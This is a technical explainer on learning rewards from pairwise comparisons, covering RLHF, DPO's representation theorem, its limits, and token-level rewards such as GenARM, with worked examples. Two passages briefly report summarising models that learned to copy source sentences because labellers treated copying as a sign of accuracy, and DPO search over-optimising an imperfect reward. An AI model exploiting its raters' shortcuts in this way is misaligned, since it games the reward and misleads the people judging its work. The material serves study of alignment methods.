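# What proofs that a model can express any reward do and do not show about reward learning

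## What is reward learning from comparisons?

Reward learning from comparisons trains an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. A person, or sometimes another AI model, picks one output from each pair. A learning algorithm infers a reward function from many such picks. The function gives each output a number, and further training makes the system more likely to produce outputs with high numbers. The method is now a common step in making language models, where it helps turn a program that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

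Learning rewards from comparisons is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and robot simulations, and asked which clip they preferred. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Comparing is also easier than scoring. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, they found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used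 the method on the wide mix of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

### From choices to rewards

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the text it produces. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. A language model is a policy that produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward function r(x, y) scores response y to prompt x.

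*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions can change, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The learning algorithm receives only that choice, not a reward for either answer, so it needs some assumption about how rewards give rise to choices.

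The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo points, only the gap matters. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 105 and 104, so adding the same number, the per-prompt constant, to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any comparison between them.

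Real choices are about as noisy as the model allows for. The labellers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time. This is a different quantity from the 73% above. If every pair had the same reward gap and the labellers chose independently, that much agreement would require a gap of about 1.6. Still, Bradley-Terry is a rough assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues already had to modify it by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because raters sometimes make mistakes however obvious the better option is. The standard version also gives every rater the same reward function, though raters differ in expertise, attention and values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as only a local approximation to a complicated feedback process.

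### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to use the comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Two stages follow.

In the first stage, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Write y_w for the response that the rater preferred and y_l for the other one. The reward model's loss on that pair is

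−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the choice the rater actually made. If the reward model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the average over the dataset amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. This is called an explicit reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained one with 6 billion parameters on rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss, so they had to fix the zero point, and they set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. When they trained reward models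 on some groups of labellers and tested them on another, the models correctly predicted about 70% of the new group's choices, compared with 72% for the groups they were trained on.

The second stage trains the policy by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

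E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and increases as they differ more. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly differences from the reference are penalized.

There are two good reasons for this penalty. First, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, without it the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward, even if the reward function is perfect. Second, the reward model is far from perfect. It was trained on responses from the reference policy (or something close to it), and Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the new policy within the range where the reward model's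 scores could be trusted.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues already wrote down in 2019:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability, π_ref(y|x), multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), which grows with the reward, and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

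To see why this is the optimum, take logs and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r) for each prompt x. The first term does not depend on π, the policy being trained, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_r.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Z(x) is about 1.34 and the best policy gives the good response a probability of about 40%. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that this probability rises to more than 99.9%.

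With real text, nobody can compute Z(x) this way. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so each excerpt has more than 10^112 possible continuations. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and adjustment, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This works, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to keep generating new responses throughout training.

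### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second stage. Their method, DPO, starts from the rearranged formula above, which writes the reward in terms of its own best policy. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them:

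r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

The toy case with β = 1 confirms this. The good response's probability rose from 20% to about 40%, and the log of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.70. The bad response's probability fell from 80% to about 60%, which gives −0.30. These values are the original rewards of 1 and 0, each lowered by log Z(x), which is 0.30 here, so the gap between them is still 1.

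DPO then treats the policy itself as the unknown. It puts the right-hand side into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π_r:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

This loss depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute directly. Training becomes a single supervised stage on a fixed set of comparisons. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

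The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward. Every language model has one, given a reference policy and a value of β, whether or not it was trained with DPO. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress that an implicit reward model closely resembles an explicit one. Both can be trained from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss, and they differ only in how they compute the score.

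In principle, DPO and RLHF also lead to the same policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) state in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the same policy minimises the population loss of both methods, which is the loss averaged over the whole source of data instead of a finite sample. They add that both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

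DPO's simplicity made it popular. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF pipelines in the open when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. He says DPO set off a wave of open research after a few months of searching for the right data and settings. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current post-training recipes. The openly documented OLMo 3 models go through all three in that order, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. Their DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs, of which another language model, rather than a person, judged 125,000.

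### Five separate questions

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the implicit reward can express every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. They concluded that they "do not lose any generality in our reward model". A proof of this kind is a representation theorem. A guarantee about the trained model would depend on the answers to five different questions, though it is easy to read such a guarantee into the theorem.

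1. Can the model express the right reward? This is the question a representation theorem answers. It does so for an unrestricted policy class, one that contains every possible assignment of probabilities to responses, as if each sat in its own cell of an enormous table. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the ideal policy may lie outside what it can represent.

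2. Do the data determine it? Many reward functions may fit the same comparisons, even if there is no limit on how many comparisons one collects. The per-prompt constant is one example. If raters disagree about what is good, it is not even obvious which reward function the comparisons should reveal, and Liu and colleagues regard choosing that target as the central difficulty.

3. Are there enough data? Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a cheerful style, but used 60,000 for summaries. The number is not the whole story, because comparisons between responses of one kind may say little about the responses that a new policy will produce.

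4. Does training find it? A good policy can exist, and the data can single it out, without the training algorithm ever arriving there. Ziegler and colleagues tested this for PPO with a reward function they knew exactly, which let them estimate the best achievable result. After 2 million sampled continuations their policy still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

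5. Is the resulting policy good? The natural measure is regret, the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best one available. Fitting the comparisons well does not guarantee that this loss is small. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and on one dataset labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy, and concluded that what the labellers rewarded was not the quality they had hoped to teach.

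## How does the proof that any reward can be expressed work?

The proof is only a few lines long. It takes an arbitrary reward function and subtracts, for each prompt, the one number that turns the rewards into a policy's log-probability ratios. Before this, Rafailov and colleagues give a definition and two lemmas that establish what it means to express a reward "up to a constant".

### When two rewards count as the same

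They call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f that depends only on the prompt. An equivalence class is a complete set of reward functions that are equivalent to one another. For a prompt with three possible responses, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are in the same class as 12, 11 and 10. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 are in a different class even though they put the responses in the same order, because the gaps are twice as large.

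Lemma 1 is that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices. For pairs this is immediate, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also prove it for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. In that model, a person picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), then picks the next one from the rest by the same rule, and so on. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by exp(f(x)), which cancels. The converse also holds, because the logistic function is strictly increasing and a preference probability therefore determines the reward gap. Two reward functions that give the same probability for every pair must then be equivalent.

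By Lemma 2, equivalent reward functions have the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. In the formula for that policy, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), and these factors cancel. Anyone who needs only the policy can therefore use whichever reward function in the class is most convenient.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 is that every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form

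r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for some model π(y|x).

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any reward function r and form its best policy, π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
2. Rearrange this as in the derivation of DPO. The result is β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).
3. The left side is the implicit reward of π_r. The right side is r minus a number that depends only on the prompt, so it is in the same class as r.

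Since r was arbitrary, every class contains an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues then show that each class contains only one. Suppose two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing over all responses gives 1 on the left and exp(f(x)/β) on the right, so f(x) is zero and the two policies are identical.

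The theorem holds "under mild assumptions", which the paper's appendix specifies. The coefficient β must be positive, and the reference policy must give every response to every prompt a probability above zero. If a response had zero probability under the reference policy, its ratio would have zero in the denominator, and no policy could give it a finite implicit reward. Language models usually satisfy this second condition because the softmax function that produces their next-token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. A reference policy that discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as top-k sampling does, would violate it.

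The theorem also needs Z(x) to be finite, which the appendix does not list as a condition. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which computes Z(x) from the distribution of rewards, states this condition explicitly. The condition can fail when responses have no maximum length. Suppose the reference policy writes a response of n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is n. With β = 1, Z(x) is the sum of (e/2)ⁿ over all n, which is infinite because e/2 is greater than 1. No policy then has an implicit reward in that reward's equivalence class. With β = 2, the sum is finite and the theorem holds. This matters little in practice because real systems cap response length.

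### An example with three responses

Take β = 1 and a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 3.695 | 0.815 | 0.200 |
| Policy probability | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Implicit reward | 0.450 | −0.550 | −1.550 |

The numbers in the third row add up to Z, which is about 4.71. Dividing them by Z gives the policy. Each implicit reward is the original reward minus log Z, which is about 1.550, so the gaps between the rewards are still exactly 1.

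Starting from rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would multiply the third row and Z by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and leave the last two rows unchanged. A different reference policy would change the last two rows. If all three responses had a reference probability of 1/3, the best policy would give them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with implicit rewards of 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. The gaps between these rewards are the same as before, so they belong to the same class. DPO's form selects the member of the class for which Z(x) is 1, and the reference policy and β together determine which member that is.

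### Why the result is close to counting

Fix a prompt with n possible responses. A reward function assigns n numbers, and ignoring the constant leaves n − 1 free gaps. A policy assigns n probabilities, and because they must add up to 1, only n − 1 of them are free. Equal counts do not prove that rewards and policies match up one to one, but the exponential function supplies the rest:

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = (π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

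Any reward gap, even a negative one, gives a positive ratio of probabilities, and any positive ratio comes from exactly one gap. With two responses, this is just rewriting a probability as log odds.

The theorem is a change of coordinates. Its proof doesn't involve people, comparisons or training, and it works equally well if the reference policy samples tokens uniformly at random.

### The same step without a reference policy

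The proof does not need the reference policy either. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that every equivalence class also contains a reward of the form β log π(y|x). Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, gave a two-line version for β = 1, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also proved uniqueness. All three groups remove π_ref from the definition of Z(x) and otherwise repeat the steps above. In the example, Z becomes 11.11 and the log probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are the original rewards minus log Z. The resulting policy is optimal for a different objective, in which a bonus for entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability) replaces the KL penalty.

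Two forms can share the same theorem and still produce quite different trained models. Liu, Liu and Cohan fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same preference data with each form, using the best β for each. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, DPO scored 16.25 and the reference-free form scored 12.84. The reference-free model's answers were also about twice as long. Çağatan and Akgün compared the corresponding objectives, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, in reinforcement learning on a summarisation task. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, none of their runs with an entropy bonus beat the starting model, while training with the KL penalty remained stable and effective. They ran each setting only once, so the details may be noise. Expressiveness cannot explain either study's difference, because both forms can express any reward.

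SimPO, a popular reference-free method, shows how little expressiveness guarantees. It divides the log probability of a response by its length |y|, so its implicit reward is (β/|y|) log π(y|x). Çağatan and Akgün's proof does not cover that division. If the set of responses is finite, one can still express every class, by setting

π(y|x) = exp(|y| · (r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

and adjusting c(x) until the probabilities add up to 1. But the policy that comes out is generally not the best one for the reward. Take two responses with equal rewards, one of them one token long and the other two tokens long, and let β = 1. Their probabilities must be p and p², which add up to 1 when p is about 0.62. The policy therefore favours the shorter response by 62% to 38%, whereas the entropy objective would split them evenly. What is special about DPO's form is that the policy which expresses a reward is also the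 best policy for it.

### Other penalties

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each penalty is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy, where f is a convex function and u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty.

To find the best policy, they add a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a multiplier α(y) for each response that keeps its probability from going below zero. At the optimum,

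r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ − α(y),

where f′ is the derivative of f. The term λ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons just as β log Z(x) does. The term α(y) would not cancel, but it can be nonzero only where the best policy gives a response probability zero. Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that f′ be undefined at zero. They also require that f′ be invertible and that the reference policy give every response a positive probability.

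Forward KL, the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, meets these conditions. Its derivative is f′(u) = −1/u, and in the three-response example λ is about 2.67. The best policy is roughly 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. The values of −1/u for the three responses are −0.67, −1.67 and −2.67, so the gaps are again 1. Here λ has no simple formula like log Z, but a suitable value always exists when the number of responses is finite. Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 also meet the conditions.

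The conditions exclude the chi-squared divergence, for which f′(u) = 2(u − 1), and the theorem fails for it. In the example with β lowered to 0.5, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8125, 0.1875 and 0. The policy would be the same if C's reward were −100 instead of 0, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy. The theorem also fails for total variation, for the simpler reason that its derivative takes only two values.

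The algebra doesn't require y to be text. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem for image generators under the same conditions. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the counterpart of Lemma 2 for tasks such as route planning, where y is a route. The versions for single tokens need more care, because a language model normalises its probabilities at every token.

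Here too, forms that can express the same rewards gave different results after training. When Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue dataset, the usual KL penalty gave an alignment accuracy of 67% and forward KL gave 54%, though forward KL produced more varied responses.

### What follows from the theorem

DPO's form therefore does not exclude any Bradley-Terry preference distribution. For any true reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same preference probability for every pair of responses. This does not show that Bradley-Terry describes people's preferences well. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, matching those preferences would require three positive reward gaps that add up to zero. This is impossible for any reward function, including a policy's implicit reward.

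In the theorem's setting, a perfect fit also gives the optimal policy. Suppose choices follow Bradley-Terry, and the implicit reward of a policy π predicts the right probability for every pair of responses to every prompt. Then that implicit reward is equivalent to the true reward, so both have the same best policy. The best policy for π's implicit reward is π itself, because π_ref multiplied by π/π_ref is π. So π is the policy that ideal RLHF would find with the same β and reference policy.

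"Optimal" here refers to the penalised objective, and the optimal policy may still favour a worse response. DPO's derivation doesn't need the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the derivation conceals this assumption. In the earlier two-response example, the optimal policy with β = 1 put about 60% probability on the bad response, even though the implicit rewards had the correct gap.

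The paper is right, though, that a correct implicit reward does not ensure that the better response is more likely, and the difference is large in practice. After DPO training with β = 0.1, Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model gave the preferred response a higher implicit reward in 72% of held-out pairs, but a higher probability in only 50%. With β = 0.01, the figures were 75% and 61%.

### "For some model π"

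The "model" at the end of the theorem can be any policy in an unrestricted class, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class" in their appendix. For the 24-token continuations in the previous section, such a policy would have more than 10^112 free probabilities for a single prompt, whereas a language model has billions of parameters for all prompts together.

Universal approximation theorems for neural networks can be misread in the same way. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy if it has enough units. The proof does not bound the number of units needed, and it gives no reason to think that training on a finite set of examples will find the right weights. Engineers do not treat it as evidence that a particular trained network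 is accurate.

DPO's theorem is stronger in that it is exact and gives a formula for the policy. But the formula requires the true reward, which the comparisons were supposed to reveal. The theorem is also weaker in that it is not about networks. A lookup table with a separate cell for every response to every prompt satisfies it, yet training that table on comparisons for one prompt would not change its cells for any other prompt.

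## Does the result carry over to rewards for single tokens?

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a reward that is a log probability, or a log ratio like DPO's, also gives a reward for every token. Researchers have used these token rewards to steer a model while it writes, without retraining it, and to find out which parts of a response made it good or bad. The representation theorem doesn't directly support either use, because it is about the total reward for a whole response, and both uses depend on how that total is divided among the tokens.

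### Steering a frozen model with GenARM

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, leaves the main language model frozen, meaning that its parameters never change. A second language model, ρ, supplies the rewards:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log ρ(yₜ | x, y_{<t}),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the response and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Xu and colleagues train ρ on ordinary comparisons of whole responses, with the usual reward-model loss. To write the next token, GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities,

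π_ref(yₜ | x, y_{<t}) · ρ(yₜ | x, y_{<t})^(1/β),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all possible next tokens. Here π_ref is the frozen model. This takes one pass through each model per token.

Theorem 3 in the GenARM paper is the reference-free version of DPO's theorem, with ρ as the policy. The GenARM paper concludes that its method can guide a frozen model toward "any distribution achievable by traditional RMs" (reward models).

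GenARM works well in tests. It scored 51.4% against DPO, counting ties as half, on 300 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-4 as the judge. The sampling error is nearly 3 points, so the two are about level. Transfer-Q, an earlier method that writes a short continuation for each of ten candidate tokens before choosing one, scored 33.7% against DPO and took 130.53 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 7.28 seconds for GenARM. Steering a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter ρ recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gives a model of that size.

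ARGS, another earlier method, scored only 26.9% against DPO. It applies an ordinary reward model, trained only on finished responses, to unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model may give unfinished responses any scores and still fit the comparisons perfectly. For instance, it could score every unfinished response 0 and so give no guidance until the last token. GenARM's ρ cannot score unfinished responses arbitrarily, because its next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after every prefix (the part of a response written so far). But that requirement is a convention and does not guarantee the right guidance.

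### Normalising once or at every token

The best policy for the reward log ρ multiplies the probabilities of complete responses and normalises once, over all of them, whereas GenARM's rule normalises at every token. Theorem 3 does not connect the two formulas, and Xu and colleagues move from the first to the second by borrowing from earlier work on combining language models.

A small example shows that they can disagree. Suppose every response is two tokens long, each token is either A or B, and β = 1. The frozen model starts with A and B equally often. After A, it writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, and after B, it writes each 50% of the time. The reward distribution ρ matches the frozen model except after A, where it gives A 10% and B 90%.

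| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward distribution ρ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Optimal policy | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Token-by-token rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.17, and dividing each by this total gives the optimal policy, which starts with A about 26% of the time. The token-by-token rule starts with A 50% of the time, because both models give each first token the same probability.

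The difference comes from what happens after A, where the frozen model mostly writes tokens that ρ scores low. The products for the second token add up to 0.18 after A, compared with 0.5 after B, so the optimal policy avoids A. The token-by-token rule rescales both sums to 1, so nothing after the first token can affect which first token is chosen.

At β = 1, the resulting loss in the penalised objective equals the KL divergence from the rule's policy to the optimal one, which is 0.125 here. Over a response made of 64 independent pairs like this one (128 tokens), the losses would add up to about 8.

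The rule would produce the optimal policy if ρ started with A 26% of the time and stayed the same otherwise. For any policy, some ρ will steer the frozen model to it, as long as the frozen model gives every token a positive probability. But training looks for the ρ that fits the preference labels. The original ρ predicts that raters prefer AB to BA 64% of the time (0.45 against 0.25), and the altered one predicts 39%. If 64% is right, the altered ρ does not fit the labels. Rewriting the reward with another ρ would not help, because Xu and colleagues prove that only one ρ in the form log ρ can match all the preferences. The claim about reaching any distribution is therefore true of the whole-response formula, and of the token rule if ρ can be chosen freely, but not generally of the token rule with the ρ that fits the data.

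*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule for single tokens. The rule multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the completions the frozen model would write after that token. In the example, this average is 0.09 after A and 0.25 after B, which gives the correct 26%. But Rashid and colleagues point out that the sums involved grow exponentially with the length of the response, so *PITA* has to approximate the average with a small trained network.

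### Does the difference matter with real models?

The difference between normalising at every token and normalising over whole strings can be large. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied the same kind of product, using GPT-2 to find completions that were likely after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Normalising at every token favoured bland text such as "a great guy", since each word is plausible after either prompt. Normalising over whole strings favoured "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string probabilities and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, with the token-by-token ones.

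Chan and colleagues address this with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several responses in parallel, repeatedly dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. As the number of parallel responses grows, it converges to the whole-string product. For products of models, closer approximations were mostly more accurate on their tasks. The same procedure could be applied to GenARM's product, but it would make GenARM slower.

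In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared normalising token by token with normalising over whole strings, for methods that discard unlikely tokens before sampling. They proved that the KL divergence between the resulting distributions can grow in proportion to the maximum length. Yet when they generated text with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, normalising over whole strings made the text less similar to human writing in most settings. Token-by-token normalisation made the text longer and less repetitive. Their whole-string target was not the optimum for any reward, so these results don't support the claim that GenARM reaches the RLHF optimum, but they do suggest that missing the exact target need not make text worse.

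Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on unfinished responses, assuming that the opening of a preferred response is better than the opening of a rejected one. They proved that steering a language model with it does not match any single RLHF policy. On a summarisation task, this method still earned an average reward of 2.36 from a separate reward model, close to PPO's 2.41 and well above DPO's 0.81. So GenARM's good results, which come from comparisons with other methods and not with the exact target, are weak evidence that its rule finds the optimal policy.

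The dispute is older than RLHF. *Globally Normalized Reader* (2017) cites earlier findings that models normalised at each step are poor at correcting previous mistakes, and that models normalised over whole outputs are strictly more expressive. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019), whole-output normalisation improved machine translation, most of all for long sentences. But Gareev and colleagues cite work showing that the two kinds of language model are equally expressive in general. These claims are compatible because next-token probabilities can reproduce every distribution over responses if they can depend on the prefix in any way, but a limited model may be unable to compute the probabilities it needs, since they depend on everything that could come later.

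### Token log-ratios as advantages

DPO avoids the normalisation problem when it uses its policy with its own reference, because the product is then the policy itself, whose next-token probabilities already add up to 1. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what the token log-ratios of such a policy mean in *From r to Q*.

They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and s′ is the state after adding it. Each token may earn a reward r(s, a). The soft value V(s) summarises the reward still to come: it is β log of the average of exp(R/β), where R is the remaining reward and the average is over the reference policy's completions. Once the response has ended, V is zero. The optimal policy π* then satisfies

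β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the token, which measures how much choosing it improves the expected outcome. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proved that log-ratios of this kind can represent every token-level reward function, in the sense that they predict the same preferences between whole responses and have the same optimal policy.

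In the two-token example, starting with A has an advantage of log(0.265/0.5), or −0.64, and starting with B has one of 0.39. A's advantage is negative because the frozen model would probably follow it with another A. If B follows A instead, that second token has an advantage of 1.61. These numbers depend on the frozen model as much as on the reward. If the frozen model wrote B 90% of the time after A, the advantage of starting with A would be 0.22 instead of −0.64, even with the same rater preferences.

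This matters for proxy tuning, which applies a small tuned model's token log-ratios to a larger model. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as steering the large model with the small model's advantages. But those advantages are defined as if the small reference model will write the rest of the response, so using them to steer the large model again doesn't generally give the exact optimum.

The theory also implies that searching for likely text under an optimal policy is the same as searching for text with high penalised reward. When Rafailov and colleagues kept five candidate partial summaries at a time instead of one, their DPO models' win rates rose by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. The researchers took this as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

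### Potential-based shaping

The extra term V(s′) − V(s) is an example of what reinforcement learning calls potential-based shaping. Designers often add small rewards along the way to help a system learn faster, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. If a robot gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping back, it can do well by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward added for each step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. Stepping back then subtracts exactly what stepping forward added. They also proved that any other addition can change the optimal policy in some environments. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these added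 rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with Φ in its value estimates, as a first guess about which states are promising.

Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for the first and the last, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(x). If Φ is zero at the end of every response, the total changes by −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. The potential therefore cannot be inferred from comparisons of whole responses.

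The converse also holds for text. Any two ways of dividing the same totals among tokens are shaped versions of each other, even if one puts the whole reward on the final full stop. There is only one way to reach a given prefix, so we can define Φ at each prefix as the sum of the differences between the two divisions up to that point.

Here are three divisions of the rewards in the two-token example.

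| | AB: first token | AB: second token | BA: first token | BA: second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −1.39 |
| GenARM: log ρ | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| DPO: log ratio to the frozen model | −0.64 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0 |

In each row, AB's total is about 0.59 higher than BA's, so all three predict the same 64% preference. But their rewards for individual tokens differ. GenARM's form gives the two first tokens equal rewards, while DPO's form gives A a negative reward and B a positive one.

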